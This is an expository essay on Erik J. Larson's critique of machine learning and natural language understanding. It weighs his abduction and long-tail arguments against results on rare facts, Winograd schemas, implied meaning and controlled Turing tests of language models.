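# Erik J. Larson's critique of big data, machine learning and natural language understanding

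## Larson's argument that machine learning depends on what is frequent in its data

Erik J. Larson is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who works on natural language processing, the part of computing that deals with human language. He once worked at Cycorp, the Texas company behind Cyc, a decades-long attempt to give computers common sense by writing down by hand the everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that speakers take for granted. He is best known for *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (Harvard University Press, 2021), in which he argues against the belief that human-level AI is inevitable and that present methods already lead to it. He also writes a newsletter, Colligo.

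A second book, *Augmented Human Intelligence*, which Larson wrote with the investor Chee-We Ng for MIT Press, does not seem to be out yet. The Book Company, a distributor, listed it for 27 October 2026, and Massive Bookshop gives 11 May 2027. Larson expects it in January, according to *After AI*, a Colligo post from about 2026. Judging by the publisher's description, his view of the technology has not changed much. In that description, most leading models still rely on "statistical induction at scale" and have no grasp of meaning or purpose, and Larson and Ng prefer systems that support human judgment to systems that imitate it.

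### Deduction, induction and abduction

Larson's argument rests on a distinction he takes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who divided inference into deduction, induction and abduction. In the FARSIGHT interview *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, Larson explained deduction and abduction with the example of a wet street, which can also illustrate induction.

| Kind of inference | What one starts from | What one concludes |
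|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rain makes streets wet. It is raining. | The street is wet. |
| Induction | It rained on many days, and each time the street was wet. | Rain makes streets wet. |
| Abduction | Rain makes streets wet. The street is wet. | Perhaps it has been raining. |

In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Induction goes from observed examples to a general pattern, which the next example may break. Abduction goes from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The hypothesis is a guess, and people revise it as they look further. A wet street suggests rain, for example, but a fire hydrant may have burst. In Ben Dickson's version, written for TechTalks and reprinted by The Next Web as *Common sense is a huge blind spot for AI developers* (2021), the sun is out and the sidewalk is dry, so the walker drops the idea of rain. The walker then notices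 a street-washing truck parked down the road and decides that it wet the street.

Abduction is a fallacy when judged as a deduction, because "If rain, then wet; wet; therefore rain" does not follow. Larson stresses this. According to *Book Summary and Review III* (2023), an anonymous blog essay that discusses the book at length, he argues from this difference in logical form that neither deduction nor induction can turn into abduction.

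### The argument step by step

Larson's first premise is that machine learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, is only induction. A spam filter, for example, fits a rule to emails that people have marked as spam or not, then applies that rule to new emails. Larson calls machine learning "just automated induction", and researchers who do not share his conclusions say the same. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes it as "in essence, automated induction" and adds that its enormous practical success has brought the philosophical problem of induction no closer to a solution.

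Larson infers from this a limit that he calls the empirical constraint. A system can use only information that is in its data and that it can extract without help. His example is software that labels the names in a text as companies, people or products. Suppose a company is called Blue Box, and a post says that someone decided to name an operating system "Blue Box". A human reader sees at once that the name now refers to the product. An engineer could supply that information during training, but this would be useless, because nobody will be there to supply it when the software processes new posts.

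Larson pairs this with a frequency assumption, and he treats both as restatements of the fact that induction works by counting. The more often a feature appears with a given answer, the more useful it is in training. Systems that learn this way therefore have trouble with sarcasm. If someone writing about a blizzard posts "Get me some sunscreen!", an advertising system offers sunscreen, because people mostly mean such words literally. Board games suit this kind of learning because, as Larson puts it, they make up "a kind of bell-curve world" in which the best moves are also the ones that most often lead to wins. A street in Manhattan suits it less well because exceptions are common there.

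Larson calls diminishing returns "saturation", the point at which more examples no longer improve performance. If a system is not good enough by then, he argues, machine learning cannot solve the problem. He cites Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, who said in 2013 that more data still improved the company's systems, but by less than before.

Many engineers would accept these limits in some form. Larson's argument depends more on his next claim, that many of the inferences people make every day are not in any data. For example, someone who knows that Julie never works on Saturdays sees her at her desk on a Saturday and supposes that she is covering for a sick colleague. A record of Julie's past Saturdays contains no such case. Peirce's formula for abduction starts from a *surprising* fact, and surprising facts are by definition infrequent. They belong to what statisticians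 call the long tail, the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of all cases.

If people use abduction there, and if the three kinds of inference do not reduce to one another, then no amount of induction will supply it. Larson told TechTalks that combining kinds does not help either, since deduction and induction "can't be combined to get a third". By this argument, hybrid systems, which join hand-written rules to learned models, cannot lead to general intelligence. His example of a hybrid that falls short is IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* He also dismisses earlier attempts to program abduction directly. He considers abductive logic programming, from the 1980s and 1990s, to be deduction under another name, and Bayesian networks, which compute the probabilities of causes, to be a variant of induction. As for a real theory of abduction,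 he writes in the book that "no one is working on it — at all", a line quoted in The Critic's *The limits of logic* (2022). Even so, in 2021 he was building a hybrid for practical use, joining GPT-3, an early large language model (a neural network trained to predict text), to databases of facts to improve search and question answering.

### Where the argument is open to attack

The label "induction" for machine learning is open to dispute. *Theory of Machine Learning with Limited Data* (2022) proposes that learning from a training set means explaining it, which is what Peirce called abduction, and aims to prove that 14 of the most popular textbook methods work this way. This does not fully answer Larson, because for him abduction includes coming up with the hypothesis "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities", whereas a textbook method searches a range of hypotheses that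 its designer has already fixed. Still, if the same procedure can be described as either induction or abduction, we cannot tell from the label alone what it can do.

A larger gap in the argument lies between how a system learns and what it can do once trained. Even if training is entirely inductive, the differences in form between the three kinds of inference do not show that a system trained by one cannot learn to carry out another. A network that has to predict the next word of a detective story will predict better if some part of it works out who committed the crime, and training will then strengthen that part. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, William Hasselberger's 2021 review in The New Atlantis, retells Larson's example of abduction in which Edgar Allan Poe's detective Dupin concludes from hair, shrieks and an unrobbed house that the murderer was an orangutan. Human writing is full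 of such reasoning, spelled out. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained systems have learned to do it.

The phrase "in the data" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the data contain the exact case, or only that they contain enough information for someone to work it out. In the first sense, Larson is right that many inferences are missing from the data, but it is far from clear that learning systems can only look cases up. In the second sense, learning systems clearly cannot go beyond their data and input, but people cannot go beyond their experience either. The observer who explains Julie's Saturday draws on a lifetime of knowledge about jobs and illness.

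Hasselberger criticizes Larson from the opposite direction and thinks he concedes too much to machines. Abduction is problem-solving with a target, such as the right reading of an ambiguous sentence, and one can imagine training a system to reach one. Much of common sense has no target. People strike up a friendship or talk in an elevator without an aim that anyone could write down in advance. If Hasselberger is right, a machine could master abduction and still lack most of what Larson wants from it. *Book Summary and Review III* makes a related objection, that "abduction" is a blanket word for many separate mental mechanisms.

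### What Larson has said about scale

In the 2021 interview, Dickson asked Larson about the view of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, that researchers should stick to methods that improve as data and computing power grow. Larson called the scaling of data-driven AI (training larger models with more data and computing power) "fundamentally flawed as a model for intelligence". He said people do not just consult the past, "captured, say, in a large dataset", to decide what to think about the future.

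Language models then improved enormously, largely by the route he had ruled out. Larson admits this in *After AI*, where he credits a "quantum jump" in his own field to huge amounts of computing power, an equally huge capture of human writing, and attention, a mechanism that lets a model relate all the words of a passage to one another at once. Attention already existed in 2017, when a paper by Google researchers showed that a language system could rely on it instead of the older step-by-step processing. Attention also removes most of the force of the Blue Box example, because the words "operating system" stand right next to the name and a model that reads the whole passage can use them. Larson also says that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, used his book as training data and then "impressively went about answering" the hard language questions he had posed in it. He is part of a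 class action against the company. He is disappointed that the models' success taught nobody anything about the human mind.

By his own account, then, saturation failed as a forecast about language. He still objects to scale, but in a different form. In April 2026, Larson (2026) turned to grounding in *The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now*. Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world it stands for, such as the word "cup" and the cup on the kitchen table. He argues that text is a record of connections that other people have made. A system that learns from text picks up regularities among the words but never makes those connections itself, and more text does not change this: "Correlation does not turn into reference by getting bigger." Infants, by contrast, learn about support and containment from fairly few encounters, by handling things and seeing what happens.

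This complaint differs from Larson's 2021 claim that there were conclusions a system could not reach, which would be refuted if a system reached them. Even if a system answered every question about cups correctly, Larson could still deny that its word "cup" refers to anything. He does make one testable prediction, that a model should perform worse in slightly unfamiliar physical situations, such as those involving an object balanced in an odd way or a container with an unusual opening.

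Viraj Kulkarni, reviewing the book in The Wire Science's *In Erik Larson’s New Book, a Cogent Case Against the Inevitability*, objected that Larson never defines intelligence. The FARSIGHT interview, which took place after the summer of 2022, partly fills this gap, because Larson names two tests there. The first is real understanding of language, and he said that a legitimate test of it "would convince me that an AI was intelligent". The second is navigating open, changing surroundings, as a robot must on a city street or a car on an unmapped rural road. Both test what a system does, and neither is defined in terms of grounding.

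### The long tail in numbers

Arithmetic partly determines how much a long tail of rare cases hurts a system that learns by counting. Suppose there are 100,000 rare kinds of case, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being the next to turn up. Together they make up 10% of all cases. The chance that a given kind has not turned up in a million examples is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. So about 37% of that 10%, or 3.7% of new cases, will be of a kind the system has never seen. In the second row of the table, the same 10% is divided among a million kinds, each ten times rarer.

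| The rare 10% of cases | Never-seen kinds after 1 million examples | After 10 million | After 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 kinds, each one in a million | 3.7% of new cases | 0.0005% | practically none |
| 1 million kinds, each one in ten million | 9.0% of new cases | 3.7% | 0.0005% |

Within each row, enough data nearly closes the gap. Ten times the data shrinks the gap in the first row by a factor of about 8,000, and a longer tail only means that more data is needed. But the gap persists if the tail lengthens as fast as the data grow. If a learner goes from one million examples to ten million while the world changes from the first row to the second, its gap is 3.7% both times. Larson's remark that any dataset is a small "time slice" of a world that keeps producing new situations amounts to a claim that the tail does lengthen this fast.

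The calculation also assumes that the learner carries nothing over from one kind to another, so it is wrong about every kind it has not seen. For language, this clearly underestimates the learner. Most long sentences are new to their readers, who understand them because the words and constructions are familiar. But the calculation overestimates the learner in another way, by counting a single example as enough to learn from.

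Larson's argument needs both conditions. If the tail is fixed, more data will cover it. If the learner generalizes well enough from what it has seen, it can handle kinds of cases it has never met, and the length of the tail then matters little.

### Rare facts in language models

The best place to look for Larson's effect is in isolated facts, because they nearly meet the second condition by themselves. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays.

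Kandpal, Deng, Roberts and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), correctly answered about 25% of questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about ten thousand. To check that the documents caused the difference, the researchers retrained a smaller model without some of them, and it did worse on the matching questions. Bigger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on the rarest. These results are close to what the frequency assumption predicts for the systems of 2022.

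Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) gave a theoretical reason in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They drew on Alan Turing and I. J. Good's result that the share of examples whose kind has appeared exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be of a new kind. The first row of the table fits this result. After a million examples, about 37,000 kinds have appeared exactly once, which is 3.7% of the million and matches the figure for unseen kinds. Applied to arbitrary facts, the result means that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there only once, one should expect a model fresh from that training to state at least 20% of birthdays wrongly. The bound applies to false statements, so a model can avoid it by saying that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues attribute confident errors largely to tests that give no credit for such an answer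 and so reward guessing. More data is therefore not the only remedy, and a system that can identify which facts it has barely seen does something that Larson's account of machine learning as counting leaves out.

How often something must appear in the data for a model to learn it also depends on the model's size. Researchers trained versions of OLMo, an open family of language models, with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, and mixed entirely new tasks into the training text at controlled frequencies. Only the larger versions learned the tasks that were both infrequent and complex. Larger models can learn more from the same few examples, which the arithmetic above does not account for.

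Web search changes the situation more than either. Kandpal and colleagues had already found that a model depended less on its training data when it was given relevant documents with the question. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for its models, gives a rough idea of how much search helps. GPT-4o answered about 38% of them correctly without searching, and in March 2025 OpenAI reported 90% for a version that could search the web. Frequency in the training text matters far less for such questions, because a model can use a fact that appears on only one web page nearly as well as a famous one, provided that the search finds the page. The empirical constraint still applies in a weaker form, since somebody must have written the fact down, and search is little help with a sentence or a situation that nobody has explained in writing yet.

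## Pronouns that need common sense: the Winograd schemas

Readers often need knowledge of the world to understand a sentence, and researchers saw long before modern machine learning that this would be hard for computers. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) gave the example of a boy who looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Every reader picks the enclosure, because a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would pick the right meaning.

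Warren Weaver's 1949 memorandum started much of the research on machine translation. In it he suggested that a program could determine a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who already know the relative sizes of pens and boxes. When colleagues proposed giving the machine that knowledge too, he answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", and that none could be long enough. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for getting a machine to do so. Larson takes up this argument, an early version of his own about inference.

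### How a Winograd schema works

Pronouns raise the same problem. Linguists call it anaphora when a word such as "it" or "they" refers back to something already mentioned. The computer scientist Terry Winograd gave a famous example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" refers to the demonstrators. NYU's online collection of such sentences includes Winograd's remark that a translator into French has to decide which group "they" means, since French has a masculine and a feminine "they". In an earlier version of the example, the people who wanted the permit were women.

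In 2010 Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed a test made of such pairs, which he named Winograd schemas. The two sentences in a schema differ by one or two words, which changes what the pronoun refers to. In his best-known schema, the first sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the second replaces "big" with "small".

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern described what makes a good schema. An ordinary adult should see the answer at once. The meanings of single words should not settle it, which rules out a sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, since pills cannot be pregnant. Above all, a program must not be able to find the answer from how often words occur together. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is a bad schema because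 "racecar" and "fast" occur together so often that a program could ignore the rest of the sentence. Levesque and colleagues replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They called a good schema "Google-proof", meaning that a huge collection of text would probably not help a program solve it, unless someone had posted the answers on the web.

The pairs protect the test against simple tricks. The examiner picks one sentence of each pair at random, so a program that always chooses the nearer noun will be right about half the time. To do better, it has to use the word that differs between the two sentences.

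### What Larson concluded from them

The schemas suited Larson's argument because Levesque's condition on word frequency removes what Larson thinks machine learning depends on. Resolving the pronoun then looks like abduction. Fear of violence would explain why the councilmen refused a permit, so the councilmen are probably the ones who feared it. Levesque and colleagues thought it "wildly implausible" that any statistical property of "feared" and "advocated" could switch the answer. Brandon Bennett concluded in *Semantic Analysis of Winograd Schema No. 1* that the councilmen example by itself requires detailed common-sense knowledge and special methods of inference.

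Larson gave many sentences of this type. *Harvard U Press Computer Science Author Gives AI a Reality Check* (Mind Matters, 2021), a report on his book and on a talk he gave that November, explains that people use context to infer whom a pronoun refers to, while computers cannot and "get stuck". Larson told the audience that without a fundamental innovation, the attempt to build AI that can do everything people can do was "doomed to failure". Pronouns matter so much to his argument because, according to a review published by the Independent Institute, he regards understanding natural language as "tantamount to true AI".

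### How a language model chooses

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text. To answer a schema, one replaces the pronoun with each candidate in turn and chooses the candidate that makes the text more probable.

For the trophy schema, both texts are the same up to "because the". If "is too" is also equally likely after either noun, only the noun and the last word can make one text more likely than the other. The figures in this table are invented.

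| End of the text | Probability of the noun | Probability of the last word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the trophy is too big" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| "the suitcase is too big" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| "the trophy is too small" | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| "the suitcase is too small" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.240 |

With "big", the trophy scores 0.150 and the suitcase 0.020. With "small", the suitcase scores 0.240 and the trophy 0.012. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google found that the method works better if it leaves out the noun's own probability and compares only the probability of the words after it. A model's general preference for one of the nouns then does not affect the result.

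Simply counting phrases could not produce these numbers. People probably complain about oversized suitcases more often than about oversized trophies, so counting would favor the wrong noun. The suitcase gets only 0.05 if the earlier words "doesn't fit in" make "big" less likely after "suitcase". This may or may not amount to knowing something about containers, but it is more than the word association Levesque wanted to exclude.

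### From chance to 90%

The only contest based on the challenge took place in 2016. The organizers tested six systems on 60 pronoun problems, which were passages from existing texts rather than schemas, and the best system got 58% right. They awarded no prize, according to NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. The same system scored 52.8% on the standard set of 273 schema sentences, where guessing gives 50%. The scores below come from *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022).

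| Date | System | What it learned from | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Winner of the contest | Mainly pairs of causes and effects | 52.8% |
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's language models | Ordinary text | 63.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned | Ordinary text, then pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Ordinary text, then WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Ordinary text | 88.3% |

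In a 2015 study of 143 schemas, people got 92% right.

The older approach, which used hand-written rules and facts, had faced a problem similar to Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia problem. One reasoning program solved 84% of the schemas when a person translated the sentences into logic and supplied the background knowledge. It solved fewer than half when software translated the sentences.

Pre-training brought the first large improvement. BERT and RoBERTa, language models from Google and Facebook, learned by predicting hidden words in huge amounts of ordinary text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, improved results again. The jump to 90% came from fine-tuning RoBERTa on WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 sentences that Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had collected from paid online workers. They used an algorithm to remove sentences that simple classifiers could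 solve too easily, but the quality was still uneven. In one sentence, a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tables, or the tablecloths, "were square".

GPT-3's score is a bigger problem for Larson than RoBERTa's. RoBERTa had been fine-tuned on thousands of pronoun problems, but GPT-3 scored within two points of it after training only on ordinary text.

### Did the models need common sense?

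In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, wrote to Ernest Davis that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and bring no progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues now say he was right. Their verdict is worth taking seriously because two of them, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped design the test. They think they were wrong to assume that a machine must use common sense for pronouns because people do. A model that solves the trophy sentence may be unable to use the same fact about containers when following a story about packing or planning how to load a truck. They also note that models that chose the right noun often could not pick out the correct explanation for it. Browning and LeCun (2023), in *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*, agree that the models that beat the test still seemed to lack common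 sense.

Bad schemas may explain part of the models' success. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that word associations reveal the answer in 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs far more often than trees. But a system that solved all 37 this way and guessed the other 236 would score only about 57%.

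Contamination, the presence of a test's questions in a model's training data, could explain more. The schemas have been on the web with their answers for years, and hundreds of articles quote the trophy sentence, so Levesque's proviso no longer holds. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that RedPajama, an open collection of training text, contains 58.2% of the standard items. A model that memorized all of these and guessed the rest would score about 79%.

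The best evidence against memorization comes from schemas that nobody had published. GLUE, a collection of language tests, includes 145 questions based on such schemas. In 2018 models did no better on them than a program that always gives the more common answer. By June 2019 one system had reached 89.0%, and the fine-tuned RoBERTa that scored 90.1% on the public set scored 85.6% on the GLUE questions. So contamination may have raised the public scores somewhat, but the models of 2019 could solve schemas they had never seen.

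### Rewording the sentences

If a model understands a sentence, it should also understand a paraphrase. Gevers and colleagues at the University of Antwerp tested this on the 1,267 WinoGrande sentences that researchers usually use for evaluation. Each sentence has a blank in place of the pronoun, and they reworded it so that the blank came at the end. The trophy example might become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and the thing that is too big is the ___." Five language models suggested paraphrases. The researchers chose among them, corrected 433 by hand and dropped 82 items that were faulty to begin with.

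All ten main models they tested did worse on the paraphrases. LLaMA 2 70B, a model from Meta, fell from 78% to 70%, and Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 74% to 68%. Memorization explains little of this. Only 22 of the sentences appear in RedPajama, and models trained on RedPajama did not do significantly better on those 22. None appear in the Pile, another open collection, yet models trained on the Pile also did worse on the paraphrases. Memorization seems to explain more of the drop on Levesque's older schemas, which are all over the web. On a sample of 100, LLaMA 2 70B fell from 88% to 66%.

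Gevers and colleagues also changed the scoring. For the original sentences, they compared the probability of the words after the noun, as in the "last word" column of the table above. In the paraphrases nothing comes after the noun, so they compared the probabilities of the nouns themselves. This puts rare or long names at a disadvantage, regardless of the sentence's meaning. They suggest that their new scoring measures the ability better and that this could explain the drop. If it does, the drop is not evidence that rewording confuses the models. To find out, one would have to score both versions the same way, for example by asking a model which noun is meant.

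### Easy questions for the models of 2026

LLaMA 2 and Gemma 2 date from 2023 and 2024, and a broader test of easy questions gives a better idea of current models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions about everyday matters, some with images. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants. The researchers kept a group only if at least one earlier model had failed the original and at least three out of four people had solved it.

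The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which required a model to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each. The five best models did this for 86% of the groups on average.

That is less damning than it sounds, since one wrong answer in sixteen counts as failure. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all sixteen right in only 61% of groups (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61). The errors must therefore cluster on particular questions. The researchers did not apply the stricter standard to people, who got 91% of the original questions right on one try.

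Language causes few of the remaining failures. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, for instance by miscounting objects. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 89% on the strict measure for the 18 groups on reasoning and language, or about 16 groups. This sample is small and has no separate category for pronouns.

One kind of error does fit Larson's account. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook answer to a well-known puzzle even though the question differed in a key detail. Frequent patterns in the data still lead models to wrong answers, but the best models now make this mistake occasionally.

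### Whether this refutes Larson

Larson's argument implied that a system that learns from frequencies will fail when frequency does not reveal the answer. The results on unpublished schemas are enough to show that this was wrong for pronouns, and they were more than two years old when he gave his talk in November 2021. He could reply that the models had found subtler statistical patterns than the ones Levesque excluded, and Kocijan and colleagues do now consider the original measure of frequency, the number of Google results, much too simple. But he would then be conceding that induction can do far more than he said.

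Larson could also say that pronouns were a poor test of common sense. This is reasonable, and the schemas alone cannot refute it. But if a machine can solve the schemas without common sense, its earlier failures may also have had little to do with common sense, and Larson can no longer use them as evidence. Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist, raised this difficulty at a conference in 2012, when he asked the test's designers whether success on it would by itself convince them that a system was intelligent.

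Larson could have avoided the ambiguity by saying in advance what would change his mind. He could have asked for a near-human score on new, unpublished schemas, with the same answers after rewording. He could also have asked the system to explain its choice, as Charles Ortiz, another AI researcher, had proposed in 2013. A third demand could have been that the system use the same knowledge elsewhere, so that a model that can identify why the trophy does not fit can also say which of several suitcases to buy. A model that met all three demands would have refuted Larson, while one that met only the first would have discredited the schemas as a test of common sense.

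Larson's later concession about Claude does not settle the matter, because by his account the model had trained on his book. Testing Claude on new questions of the same kind would show whether it could answer them without having read his.

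## Conversation and implied meaning

The right answer to a Winograd schema is always one of two nouns in the sentence, but what a speaker means in conversation may not be in the sentence at all. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about the hearer's abilities, but the speaker is asking for the salt. Someone on a beach holiday who sees pouring rain and says "Lovely weather" means the opposite. Pragmatics is the study of how context lets speakers mean something more than, or different from, the literal meaning of their words.

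Answers can be indirect too. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*, give the example of Bo, who offers to help a friend, Aya. Aya replies, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." Bo understands this as a suggestion to go and buy them. To get there, Bo has to supply several facts that Aya left out:

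- Aya is answering the offer and has not changed the subject.
- Helping Cai would also help Aya, perhaps because they are preparing the same party.
- Nobody has bought the drinks yet.
- Bo is able to buy them.

Aya can withdraw the suggestion without contradicting herself by adding that Cai must have gotten around to it by now. The third fact then no longer holds, and Bo drops the conclusion. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of implied meaning an implicature, and linguists call its withdrawal cancellation.

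### Larson's examples

For Larson this is abduction. Bo looks for a hypothesis that would explain why Aya mentioned Cai, and revises it when Aya says more. According to Hasselberger's review in The New Atlantis, Larson thinks people also rely on abduction to understand irony, metaphor and stories, and to hold a natural conversation. Because he believed that no machine could perform abduction, he called the state of the art in machine reading comprehension "pitiful" in his 2021 book.

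In the FARSIGHT interview, Larson said there is a big difference between "me riding a horse and a horse riding me". He thought language models would miss it because they have no sense of compositionality, the way a sentence's meaning depends on how its words are put together. The example fits his argument about frequency. Since people ride horses and not the reverse, a system that relies on which words usually occur together will get the second phrase backwards.

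This claim looks much weaker now. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* tested people and models on short statements about who did what to whom, each followed by a question. GPT-5 made no mistakes, and neither did Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, when it was scored by comparing the probabilities it gave to the right and wrong answers. People who could not look back at the statements did worse than a range of models. Unlike Larson's horse example, the puzzles do not set word order against what usually happens, but a model that could not track how words combine could hardly have solved them all.

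Nautilus' *Who's Smarter* (2024), which compares language models with five-year-olds, gives two similar examples. Models "may struggle" with "Can you pass the salt?", and they "might not grasp" that rain is a reason to take an umbrella unless a text states this. No result could refute claims hedged like that. The salt question is also a poor example for Larson's purposes. Arai and Ren (2026) point out in *DRInQ* that it is a request whether someone asks it indoors or outdoors, so a system could learn its meaning from frequency alone.

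Arai and Ren give a better example of their own. A timid guest who asks a host sitting by an open window "Don't you feel cold?" wants the window closed. Someone who asks a friend in a T-shirt the same question is suggesting that the friend put on a jacket.

### Eugene Goostman

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The University of Reading held such a test at the Royal Society in London in 2014. After five-minute chats, 10 of the 30 judges mistook a program called Eugene Goostman for a human, according to Slate (2014), and the BBC reported a "world first".

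The claim rested on Turing's guess that by about 2000, interrogators would correctly tell machine from human no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this was a forecast. Turing's actual criterion was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as in a parlor game where a man pretends to be a woman.

Goostman's persona was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in a foreign language, which excused mistakes in its English and gaps in its knowledge. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that's All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that it could not tell him how many legs a camel has and said that the stork had brought it. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) compares its replies to those of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn users' input into questions.

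Larson called Goostman "a fraud" because it had succeeded by dodging questions and changing the subject. A program that does this never has to work out what the other person means. He did not fault the Turing test itself, and told FARSIGHT that it "still holds" as long as the machine does not just deflect questions and the conversation is "empathetic and understanding".

### Turing's test under controlled conditions

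Jones and Bergen (2026; first version 2025) ran the Turing test properly in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. A machine's win rate is the share of its games in which the interrogator chose it over the person, so 50% means interrogators could not tell the two apart.

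All the language models received instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Some also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a later experiment with 205 other online workers, every game lasted fifteen minutes, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

| System | Win rate, 5 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
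|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Larson could object that the persona repeats Goostman's trick, since a shy teenager can get away with short answers. But ELIZA does little except deflect, and it won less than a quarter of its games. Dodging questions also tended to give machines away, since interrogators who based their verdict on how a witness handled questions were among the most accurate. And to win most of its games, a machine has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with, which takes more than avoiding mistakes.

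GPT-4.5's lower win rate without the persona is better evidence for Larson. It won only 36% of the time, even though it had been told that it was in a Turing test. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out what that takes. Figuring out what would convince a stranger requires a guess about another mind, and GPT-4.5 relied on the people who wrote its persona to make that guess.

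Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argued that the 2025 version set the bar too low and that the test measures "human gullibility" (Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*). The interrogators' questions partly support his objection, since interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The fifteen-minute games partly address the complaint about time, but Jones and Bergen leave games of an hour or more, and games with expert interrogators, to future work.

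The models did leave traces that most people missed. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games. The original interrogators had judged 55% of these pairs correctly, compared with 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89% for GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text. GPTZero relies on how probable each word is according to a language model, so it can recognize a model's writing without finding any failure to understand. It did badly on ELIZA, which Claude identified every time. Claude relies more on what the witnesses say, and its accuracy fell to 59% against models with a persona, compared with 40% for the human interrogators. What the models said in those games evidently did little to distinguish them from people.

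A larger study supports the same conclusion. For *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges on six tasks, including conversation.

### Tests of implied meaning

An interrogator making small talk may never say anything hard to interpret. Other researchers test implied meaning directly. On a 2023 test of indirect answers to yes-or-no questions, people averaged 86.2% and GPT-4 scored between 82% and 86.5%, depending on the prompt, according to figures collected in *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026). Since that test, researchers have looked for harder material.

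Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues collected 271 implied meanings, from textbook cases to remarks in recorded telephone calls. They showed each model the context, the remark and the belief it implied, and asked whether the belief was true or false.

| Kind of implied meaning | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" implying "not all" | 100% | 100% |
| Unstated causal links in newspaper articles | 90% | 94% |
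| Short invented exchanges | 91% | 81% |
| Real telephone conversations | 78% | 60% |

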